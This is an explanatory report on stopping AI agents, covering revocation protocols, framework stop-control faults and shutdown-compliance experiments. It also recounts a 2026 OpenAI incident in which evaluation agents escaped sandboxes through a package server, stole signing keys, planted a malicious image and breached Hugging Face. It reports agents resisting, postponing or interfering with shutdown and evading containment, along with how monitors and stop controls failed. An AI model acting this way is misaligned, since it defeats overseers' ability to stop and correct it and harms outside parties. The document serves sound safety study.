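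The stop has to end what depends on A's authority while preserving what B has authorised in its own right. Removing C would be a poor remedy because C also works for B. Leaving C alone is no better if C can finish A's jobs by citing the authority it holds from B.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found late effects of this kind in widely used software. Kafka passes streams of messages between programs, and its servers check whether a program may write to a stream. In one test, a write request passed this check and was then paused. The permission was deleted, and every server applied the deletion, but Kafka still added the message to the stream when the request resumed. NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are stored or waiting even though work it has already handed out can still publish something.

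*When Does Authorization End?* shows why an ordinary revocation test misses actions that take effect after the permission is revoked. A tester normally revokes the permission, sends a new request and sees Kafka reject it. To find the fault, the tester has to revoke the permission after a request has passed the check but before it takes effect. The paper covers six routes to an action in four services, chosen for their variety, so it cannot show how common these late effects are.

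Santos-Grueiro also missed the problem at first. The original formal model of Kafka treated the revocation as finished once every broker had applied it, so the proof based on that model was correct but did not cover earlier requests that were still running. The fix was to block new uses of the permission and delay confirming the revocation until all earlier requests had finished. In a test installation with a fixed set of brokers, this closed the studied route without holding up unrelated requests.

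### Retiring authority across several services

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for stopping everything that depends on one source of authority, even when the work is spread over several companies. The protocol first retires the authority. Each grant has a version number, which they call an epoch. When the retailer retires version 7 of A's authority, its ledger moves to version 8 and never again accepts new delegations under version 7. In the same step, it freezes a list of the services the stop must cover and a list of the jobs agents have already passed between services under version 7.

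Retiring the authority prevents anyone from extending it but does not recall jobs that already carry it. The ledger therefore records which authority each job uses and which other authority would be sufficient. If B's authority would also justify the delivery, C may continue under that authority, but only after a new check that it is still valid, and without changing or enlarging the job. The switch produces a receipt that can be used only once. If the job needed the authority of both A and B, no switch is possible and the job must end. For services that must keep running, Lu has a related requirement that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

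Each service then has to block late actions. The delivery company places a barrier at a definite point in its own log and rejects every later request that relies on version 7. The companies do not share a clock, so nobody can reliably tell whether a request reached the delivery company before or after the retailer updated its ledger. The protocol therefore compares each request only with the barrier in the same company's log. The delivery company may still accept requests after version 7 is retired but before the barrier is in place. It has to issue a receipt for each of these requests and show that the request cannot lead to anything further.

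The next task is to account for messages in transit. Suppose C's server checks its outgoing queue just before C sends a booking and finds the queue empty. The delivery company checks its incoming queue just before the booking arrives and finds that empty too. Both reports are true, but the booking is still in transit. Zhu and Wang use this case to prove that local reports of inactivity, like single revocations, do not together establish a claim about the whole system.

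To close the gap, every job that passes between services carries a unique identifier and must end in exactly one of three ways. The receiving service accepts the job and includes it in its own report, rejects it at the barrier, or lets it expire under an enforced deadline. A verifier compares the identifiers of jobs sent with those of jobs accounted for. Comparing only totals would be less safe, because a lost job and a duplicate could cancel out.

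Finally, the verifier combines the services' reports. Each service signs a report that names the same stop, the same list of services and the same list of jobs in transit. The reports can arrive in any order and more than once. If a service signs two contradictory reports, the verifier records the contradiction, and a later report cannot overwrite it. A stop succeeds only if the reports together cover every service and every job.

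If the retailer wants to stop the whole system, it retires B's authority as well. The results of these two stops can be combined, unlike the sets of agents in *VERA*, because each result concerns one source of authority. A test of whether C stops when A withdraws also depends on what B is doing. A successful stop for A means that no listed service will accept a further action under A's retired authority, and a successful stop for B means the same for B's. If C has no other source of authority, it then has none left to use. The second stop also covers any job that switched from A's authority to B's during the first.

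### Why silence must not count as success

The verifier can return three verdicts. A system is quiescent if the evidence is complete and shows that nothing can still act under the retired authority. It is not quiescent if the evidence shows that something still can, such as an open booking. The verdict is indeterminate if evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the delivery company has not answered. If a booking is known to be open, the verdict is "not quiescent" even when other evidence is missing, because no report about other services would close the booking.

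Many programs treat an operation as finished if they receive no further messages within a set time. Zhu and Wang show why this is unsafe for a stop. If the delivery company reveals nothing about its queue and cannot be told to reject late jobs, the retailer sees the same silence whether the queue is empty or contains a job due at midnight. A rule that declares success after ten minutes of silence, or after an hour, would be wrong in the second case.

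An enforced expiry is different from a timeout. If the delivery company guarantees that it will discard any job not confirmed within ten minutes, and the retailer has reason to trust its clock, then the fact that ten minutes have passed is evidence that the job is gone. A timeout comes with no such guarantee, so the job may still be active after the retailer has waited ten minutes.

The same distinctions are useful in an operator's records. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, distinguishes between receiving a control instruction, enforcing it and observing its effect. It also preserves failures and indeterminate evidence instead of merging them into a single result. In the retailer's log, "C's harness received the stop", "C's harness refused new work" and "no new bookings appeared" would be three separate entries, and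 none could substitute for another.

### A test suite with 17 cases

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and tested it in 17 cases. In the runs that compare ways of stopping, a worker program confirmed that it had scheduled an action. The controller then intervened, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Runs | Late action |
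|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and installed the barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date second process | 2 | Rejected in both |

The action was already scheduled in every run, so the barrier accounts for the different outcomes. Without it, the late action still went through, even though cancelling the task and retiring the authority both worked as designed. No run used a barrier alone, so the suite does not measure how much retiring the authority contributed. Retiring the authority is meant to prevent new delegations, which these runs did not attempt.

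The other ten cases cover the verdicts and some ways of cheating. The verdict was indeterminate in two runs with missing evidence, and not quiescent when a job was still open or a message was in transit. In another run, a job moved correctly from A's authority to the current version of B's. The software also refused an action that needed the joint authority of two sources but had the authority of only one.

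All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separately written checking program confirmed every result. The program also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and then resealed to get past a simple tampering check.

The tests are very small, however. They used no outside services or network, and the "actions" were entries in a local file. The test cases use the names of real protocols to represent kinds of service, and the researchers do not claim to have tested those services. They also chose both the cases and the expected results. The tests are good evidence that the program follows its design, and they clearly isolate the barrier's role. They provide no evidence about how the protocol would perform at a real delivery company or how long a stop would take with hundreds of agents.

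### An older problem and a newer checklist

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists began studying the related problem of how to tell whether a computation has finished when it runs on many machines that start each other by sending messages. Even when every machine is idle, the computation may not have finished, because a message in transit could restart one of them.

In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting when work spread across several machines is complete. Every machine acknowledges the messages it receives, but it delays acknowledging the message that activated it until it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. The machine that started the computation is therefore the last to receive all its acknowledgements, and it can detect that the work is complete when they have arrived.

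Friedemann Mattern's 1987 algorithms detect whether a computation spread across several machines has finished by counting the messages sent and received. They work even if messages arrive late and out of order. Because the machines report their counts at different moments, the two totals can match by coincidence. One of the algorithms therefore collects both totals twice and declares the computation finished only if all four numbers are equal.

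Zhu and Wang take their treatment of messages in transit from this work, but ending an authority is different from finishing a computation. After A has stopped, C may stay busy for as long as B needs it, so a method that waits for every process to become idle might never report success. It can also report success too early, because it does not check saved schedules.

Moon Lee's 2026 technical note for the RISU Institute describes Bounded Agent Closure, a framework for taking agents out of service. According to Zhu and Wang, the framework sorts evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks it against a declared definition of closure. For the retailer, these categories might cover C's delegations, running processes, open bookings and saved schedules.

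The framework checks evidence that somebody else has collected and does not stop anything itself. Zhu and Wang's protocol carries out the stop and gathers evidence that such a checker could examine. But a checker tests only what its definition of closure covers, so if the retailer's definition leaves out saved schedules, C can pass with a schedule still in place.

### What the proofs take for granted

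All these guarantees depend on complete inventories. *VERA* calculates the right set of agents for the graph the verifier can see. Hiding a delegation from the verifier would make an agent appear to have lost its authority when it had not. Liu and colleagues therefore require each agent's organisation to sign a full list of the delegations the agent has accepted. In the replay study, their software rejected all 260 attempts to leave one out. This protects against someone omitting an entry from a signed list, but it cannot reveal a delegation that nobody recorded.

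Zhu and Wang's protocol has the same weakness in a more dangerous form. If the delivery company is on the list of services and fails to report, the verdict is indeterminate and the retailer knows that something is missing. But if C has opened an account with a second delivery company that nobody has added to the list, the verifier does not look for a report from that company. When all the listed services report correctly, the verdict is quiescent, even though C can still book deliveries through the second company.

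The services also have to cooperate. The delivery company must be able to reject requests that rely on a retired authority, list the jobs it has accepted, and sign a truthful report. An ordinary cancellation button does none of these things. If the company cannot or will not do them, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the retailer waits. *VERA* relies on other software to deliver revocation notices, and does not cover an organisation that deliberately signs contradictory statements. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee requires every request to pass through the monitored route, so it does not cover an agent with a second credential for another route.

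The proofs don't limit how long a stop can take, even with full cooperation. Zhu and Wang show that the stop eventually completes if every service recovers and every message reaches some outcome, but that might take a second or a week. An operator who needs the system to stop before the delivery company's overnight run has to measure how long each service takes to install its barrier.

None of the methods undoes an action that a service has already accepted, so the outcome for the queued booking depends on when the delivery company last checks C's authority. If it checks again before processing the queue overnight, the barrier blocks the booking. If it checks only when a job enters the queue, Zhu and Wang's protocol treats the booking as accepted before the barrier. In that case, the delivery company issues a receipt and the verdict is quiescent, although the lorry still arrives in the morning.

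This stop has failed under the stricter definition of a late effect, which dates an action from when it affects the world. Zhu and Wang's verdict means only that no service on the list will accept anything new under the retired authority. The retailer therefore has to read the receipts as well as the verdict, and cancel the booking while it still controls an account that can do so.

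## Experiments on stopping AI agents

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on a worker program written to attempt a late action. Other researchers have tested the models and software that companies use. Some of their tests measure obedience, which is whether a model stops when it receives a message to stop. Others measure enforcement, which is whether software keeps an agent from acting, whatever the model outputs. Neither kind of test measures the end state of the whole system, which also depends on work such as C's queued booking.

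### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Programmers often build a harness on a framework, a software library that calls the model and the tools and has built-in controls for pausing, cancelling or time-limiting a run. Khan tested whether these controls keep actions from taking effect in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

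The main tests used no AI model, so any fault they found was in the framework. For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal a fault and decided beforehand what would count as one. Each "action" was an entry in a log, which showed whether the action came before or after the stop.

Khan found four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Where it occurred | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
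| Orphaned work: an action takes effect after the framework reports the run as cancelled | All six | LangGraph, Microsoft and OpenAI, but only for tools that the program can interrupt |
| A task outlives its timeout: an action takes effect after the framework reports that time ran out | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI; CrewAI reports the timeout only after the action |
| Replayed execution: resuming a paused run repeats an action | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
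| Leakage between siblings: one task waits for approval while a parallel task acts | All except CrewAI | CrewAI has no approval step before an action |

Orphaned work usually comes from tools that run on a separate thread, a line of execution that the framework cannot interrupt. If the retailer cancelled C's run while such a tool was contacting the delivery company, the booking could still go through. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the tool, and the operator cannot see that. In JavaScript, even tools without a separate thread carried on after cancellation.

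The timeout results differed more, which suggests that the fault is avoidable. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

Replay happens because LangGraph resumes a paused run by restarting the current step. If A orders stock and then asks for approval of something else in the same step, A orders the stock again when the run resumes. The three frameworks that avoided this keep a record of completed work.

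Asking for approval defeats its own purpose if other actions in the same step still go ahead. Suppose an agent asks a person to approve a refund and, in the same step, tells the customer that the money is on its way. The request pauses the refund, but the message is still sent. Rejecting the refund quickly would not help, because the message goes out before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it.

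Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to see when the leak occurs. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request, parallel to it, took effect during the pause. All 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path correctly waited for the decision. A component test that puts one approval in front of one action would therefore pass, and the fault would appear only in workflows with parallel branches.

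### How often models trigger the fault

To test whether real models produce such workflows, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen to bring out the leak. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The leak occurred whenever a model requested the critical action and a harmless one in the same turn, as expected, since Khan had built the workflow with the approval on one branch and the action on another. It is uncertain how often models request both actions together.

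How often models request consequential actions together depends heavily on the task. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, two models mostly carried out consequential actions one at a time, and the combination from the live tests never appeared, though GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions together. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that naturally involve two such actions, like deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The 215 leaks are therefore a poor guide to how often leaks would happen in ordinary use. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, although the framework faults do not depend on the model.

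Users have run into some of these faults too. Khan found 13 public bug reports, of which six are about replay, two about cancellation and five about parallel approvals. None of those five describes an action going ahead during the pause.

### An outside gate as a repair

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action has to pass before it takes effect. Each request carries the identity of its run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. The gate then goes through a fixed series of checks:

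1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. The gate also blocked the other faults on every framework that had them, and it added about a millisecond to each action. Khan checked the gate's logic with formal methods and found two bugs in it.

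The repair works only if every action goes through the gate. If a programmer forgets to connect a tool, that tool bypasses the gate. Khan therefore reran the tests for the five Python frameworks on an isolated network where the gate was the only reachable address. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Actions that take another route, such as writing a file that another program reads, need separate restrictions.

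These runs come close to a combined test, because the framework's stop control, the gate and the network restriction operated together. But the network restriction was in place from the start, so the tests do not show what happens when an operator cuts the network halfway through a job. The gate also cannot recall an action it has released, and would not have helped with the booking C had already placed.

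Replacing the framework does not remove the need for something like the gate. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running work that programmers often suggest as a remedy. It prevented replay, but parallel actions continued during an approval pause, and some work still took effect after cancellation or a timeout. Temporal's documentation discloses the cancellation and timeout behaviour.

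Narrower tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* confirmed that an accepted stop had its main intended effects in one harness. However, the engine crashed on exit after a correct stop and skipped the programs that should run at the end of a session. If one of those programs was supposed to delete a schedule, the schedule would remain in place even though the stop had otherwise worked.

One of the stop tests also failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. The failure would probably not have shown up in a single run.

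### Stopping a malicious agent from outside

The owner of a website that someone else's agent is attacking can only change what the agent reads, and cannot cancel its run or revoke its keys. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a web page can halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The researchers ran them on agents built on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen without its safety training. Some agents also processed images, and others had instructions to ignore any text that told them to stop. The stop text appeared on the second page each agent visited. The researchers tried four kinds: a plain command, a suffix optimised against one model, a legal warning, and a text that an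 algorithm had developed by trial on several other models.

Agents sometimes refuse the task before reading the stop text, and the main measure excludes these runs. If 40 of 100 agents refuse before reading it and 30 of the other 60 halt as soon as they read it, the text's success rate is 50%. Counting the early refusals as successes would raise it to 70%.

Such text did not stop agents reliably. Whether an agent halted was a matter of chance and depended strongly on the model. The researchers also tested the texts on 250 legitimate tasks and found that every text halted harmless agents. A website that used one would therefore turn away customers' shopping agents.

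Even these results are optimistic, because every agent that got past its first refusal was certain to read the text. On a real website, an agent might never open the page, or its software might cut the text before it reaches the model. The benchmark also counts an agent as halted when it ends its own run or keeps refusing to continue, without checking for other copies of the agent or work it has already handed on.

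### Shutdown requests that an agent can verify

If a retailer's AI agents obey any text that tells them to stop, an outsider can shut down the business by hiding a stop instruction in an invoice. An agent so has good reason to doubt an unsigned stop message, and a test that counts this doubt as resistance would be unfair.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a way to check whether a shutdown request was genuine. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one short, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask a controller to check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

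The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). The researchers used 50 recordings from each source and tested six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of tests on the two benchmarks with no signature check.

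| Non-compliance (%) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench without signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | |

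Most models nearly always stopped when the signature check was available. Non-compliance was higher without the check for every model on at least one benchmark, often much higher. The check may not explain all of the difference, because the smaller set of tests without it also left out the instructions that named a trusted operator and the reminder that a check was possible.

The researchers also hid shutdown requests in data files, where models should ignore them. With no signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Each model received only 32 of these requests, but the results suggest that an operator who picks a model because it obeys unsigned requests may get one that strangers can also stop.

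Models sometimes failed to comply with a stop request even when its signature was valid. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished it. In 18.5% of all non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop and gave no reason to wait, but selected "postpone". These responses look more like confusion about the options than resistance, but they would still leave the agent running.

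On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant responses contained no refusal. The agent issued the next command for the task instead, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these responses.

The wording of the stop message also affected compliance. In SWE-chat, models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain requests to stop, but with only 0.3% of messages that said the team had cancelled the task. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests. A drill that always uses the same message could therefore be a misleading guide to a real emergency, when the operator might word the message differently.

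A test could give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. External judges recruited by Biyani and colleagues found tests built from real developer conversations, taken from SWE-chat, significantly less recognisable than tests built from benchmarks. Models may still recognise the SWE-chat tests, however, and the results do not show how recognition affects obedience. The non-compliance rate for SWE-chat lies between the rates for the two benchmarks, which also differ from it in their tasks and software.

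These tests exercised only one part of the shutdown process, the stop message. On the two benchmarks, the researchers did not execute the models' commands, and they counted a model as stopped if it chose to stop in its reply. The tests measure obedience well, but they don't show whether anything would have continued afterwards.

The experiments also tested one agent at a time, whereas the retailer has to stop three. Suppose each agent ignores a signed request 3.6% of the time, as the models did on average on Terminal-Bench. A request sent to all three would then fail to stop at least one of them in 3.6% to 10.8% of attempts. The lower figure applies if the agents always fail together, which is more plausible than usual here because they share a model.

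Giving the agents firmer instructions does not reliably reduce these rates. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that should take priority.

### Stopping one agent while others are running

Agents that comply with shutdown when tested alone may not comply in a group. In the original off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) proves that several agents that would each accept being switched off if alone can resist as a group once they take each other's behaviour into account. The proof covers idealised agents and does not show how often this happens in practice.

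In September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested real models in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*. According to Financial Express, agents built on 17 models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

Interference depended heavily on the setting. It was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit ban reduced it but did not eliminate it. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers had asked the agents only to explore their surroundings. When the agents had a task unrelated to the shutdown, the interference almost disappeared. The retailer's agents handle orders and returns, so 38.3% is probably much too high an estimate for them.

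Interference also fell considerably when the setting presented shutdown as routine. Regular drills are routine by design, so an organisation could measure low interference in its drills and face more of it when it has to stop the system in a real emergency.

Financial Express stresses that the experiments took place in controlled environments and do not show that AI systems would defeat a real shutdown. Perez makes a similar point about shutdown experiments in general, which show that a behaviour is possible but not that it is common. That possibility is enough reason to keep the controls that stop C out of the other agents' reach and to make no agent responsible for operating them.

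### Which layers the experiments used

The studies used different ways of stopping an agent and counted different things as success:

| Study | What was live | What counted as success | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Stop controls in the harness, later with an outside gate and a restricted network | No action takes effect after the stop | Enforcement |
| *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* | Stop message to the harness | Nothing new starts, approval requests lapse, helpers stop | Enforcement |
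| *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* | Stop message to the model, on a web page | The agent ends its run or keeps refusing | Obedience |
| Biyani and colleagues | Stop message to the model, usually signed | The model chooses to stop | Obedience |
| Knecht and colleagues | The shutdown of one agent among several | The other agents do not interfere | Interference |

No published experiment appears to have used several of the six layers at once to stop a working agent system and then checked the whole system's end state. Khan combined several controls in the runs with the gate, but checked only actions that passed through the tools under test. Zhu and Wang compared cancellation alone with cancellation plus a barrier, but on a simulated service. The *VERA* replay withdrew only one delegation at a time.

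The published figures cannot be combined to fill this gap, because they come from different models, tasks and software, and none of them shows how one layer affects another. ShutdownMod contains a hint that such effects exist. When a message told Kimi K3 to stop because its budget was nearly used up, the model wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

If the retailer sends its agents a stop message and ends their processes a minute later, to give them time to finish cleanly, an agent that reacts like Kimi could spend that minute placing as many bookings as possible. Process termination would then work as it did in its component test, but the delivery company's queue would hold more jobs than if the retailer had sent no message.

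## What happened when real AI systems had to be stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI had to use several shutdown layers against a large group of working agents, something no published experiment has tried. The company described the stop that August in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI was reporting on its own failure, but it hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings.

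The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws. They ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal server running a product called Artifactory supplied their software packages. Agents used this server to leave messages for each other and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Many were looking for a way around tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

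| Date in 2026 | What happened | Shutdown layers used |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the evaluation continue | None |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package server offline and revokes agent credentials | Removal of one server, revocation |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | None |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 19 July | Agents regain administrator access to the package server, and responders start ending the evaluation runs | Process termination |
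| 20 July | Responders remove what the agents had created and restrict the network | Process termination, revocation, network isolation |
| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads of the main model's family are shut down | Suspension of the models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the main model and its derivatives | Suspension of the models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version of the model | Suspension of the model |

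### An alert that led to no stop

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Detection and much of the diagnosis had worked, but nobody used a shutdown layer, so every path stayed open. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, and over the following week they used it to run their own commands there.

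Component tests of the shutdown layers could not have revealed this gap, because they begin after someone has decided to stop the system. A drill that starts with an ambiguous alert and leaves the decision to whoever is on call might have revealed it. OpenAI doesn't say why the staff let the run continue. An evaluation of hacking skills is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarming log may have looked normal to them.

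### A repair, a restart and a new route

The first shutdown action followed an accident late on 4 July, when heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked agent credentials. By early 6 July, they had a rebuilt server running, had blocked the routes that agents were known to have abused, and had withdrawn a credential that many agents had shared.

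Around midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the server again after finding a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The 5 July measures would probably have passed component tests, since the old server was off and the known routes were closed. But the measures did not change the models or the evaluation, so agents went back to the same unsolved tasks with the same reasons to look for a way out. The main research model had also been trained while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding a server could not remove whatever the model had learned from them.

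Revoking credentials also helps only if a service requires them. On 9 July, the rebuilt server issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not identified themselves, although the agents later failed to use these tokens to gain administrator rights. Checking that a revoked credential is refused would not reveal this problem, so the tester also has to try to get access without a credential.

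OpenAI restarted the evaluations itself, after repairing the faults it had found. Staff at the Salem plant made a similar mistake when they restarted the reactor before anyone had noticed that the breakers had failed. In both cases, the people in charge needed evidence about the whole system before restarting but had it only for the part they had looked at.

### What the agents left behind

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI was still running evaluations of the same kind on 19 July.

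During the break-in, agents had placed a program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly fetched new commands. If OpenAI had stopped its agents then, nobody would have written new commands, but the program would have kept checking for them. In Lu's example of a program that outlives the agent that started it, the operator could at least look for the program. This program was on another company's machines, and OpenAI did not know it existed.

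The agents also left material inside OpenAI. On 13 July, some of them stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate evaluation found key material from the earlier activity in a part of the server's storage that anyone with access to the server could read. They used it to make a new administrator credential.

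A test that revoked an administrator credential and checked that the server refused it could have passed, even though anyone with the signing key could make another credential. OpenAI had to replace the key to withdraw that authority, and to know this, it needed to know what the agents had taken. Authority had also passed from the first group to the second through a storage folder, without any agent delegating it. A delegation graph of the kind that Liu and colleagues use would therefore have shown no arrow between the two groups.

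The agents left behind a software image they controlled. Starting on 9 July, they had used it to replace a trusted image in the server's cache. If OpenAI had created or restarted a certain kind of container, its own systems could have fetched and run the agents' image. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. But restarting containers is an ordinary way to recover from an incident, so the recovery could have started the agents' code. A component test of process termination on a clean copy of the system would not include such an image, so restarting the copy's containers would look harmless.

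### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a central store, took full control of a host machine and created an administrator account on the package server. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned task.

The secrets included master keys for the package server and credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that agents used those credentials to interfere with monitoring. But because the secrets were all in one store, a single break-in could have disabled both the server and the tool monitoring it. Separate tests of the server and the tool would have shown that each worked, but would have missed this shared weakness.

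Ending the runs did not remove the administrator account the agents had created at 16:48. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began to end the runs. During those hours, anyone with the account's credentials could have used it. The stop required both process termination and revocation, so it took as long as the slower of the two.

### Twenty-two accounts and a forgotten checkpoint

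In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six pods (groups of containers that run together) that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut outgoing network traffic from research workloads and blocked their access to the package server, which it later removed. OpenAI does not mention rehearsing this combined shutdown.

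A component test could have shown that responders were able to delete a rogue administrator account, but not that they would find all 22. The pods, storage areas and accounts totaled 339 items. If responders had a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would have found all of them in only about 3% of such incidents. This figure is only an illustration, because not every item was equally dangerous and real oversights tend to occur together. But it shows why OpenAI was right to rebuild the whole cluster as well. A rebuild removes items that nobody has found, as long as the material used for it is clean.

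By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the main model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the files containing the models. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference (running a trained model to produce output) related to the main model. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop by then. Perhaps the first step ended existing jobs and the second prohibited new ones, or the staff's report was premature.

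The first shutdown was certainly incomplete. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) that belonged to the same family and was handling little traffic. For up to six days, people at OpenAI could have believed that the whole family was off.

The checkpoint was left out of the stop because nobody had identified it. Nothing suggests that the suspension mechanism itself failed, and it would presumably have passed a component test on any listed workload. Finding the checkpoint required a separate source of information, such as a record of every machine that had loaded files from that model family.

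### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI's plan included tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. These would make it easier to stop a whole category at once instead of collecting names one by one. They would still miss workloads that were mislabeled or never entered the system.

The second remedy, announced in August, was a time limit. Automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause the run at once if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its technical report, however, OpenAI calls the first half hour a goal and says that staff are "expected" to pause. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered.

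This rule addresses the decision of 27 June, when the responders had a genuine alert and judged that the run could continue. Under the new rule, a run is paused unless the alert is clearly found to be false. OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour requires escalation and who may decide to stop a run.

Even if everyone follows the rule, an hour can pass between detection and the decision to stop, and carrying out the stop takes more time. On 19 July, agents needed about an hour to take over a host machine, create an administrator account and gain control of part of the evaluation's own equipment. The one-hour limit is much better than five and a half hours, but OpenAI has not published anything showing that it based the limit on how fast such agents work.

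The clock also starts only when a monitor detects something. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring covers all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Fortune points out that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is trying to do.

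OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but a different monitor raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, so earlier alerts will help only if the new decision rule also works.

The third remedy was regular automated testing, in which OpenAI's own models search its research environments for weaknesses. The plan covers supporting services and system configurations as well as individual controls, so the testing could find routes that run through several components. The tests it describes check containment, meaning whether agents can get out. The plan mentions no test in which staff use several shutdown layers to stop a group of agents and then check what remains.

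### The September escape and the restart

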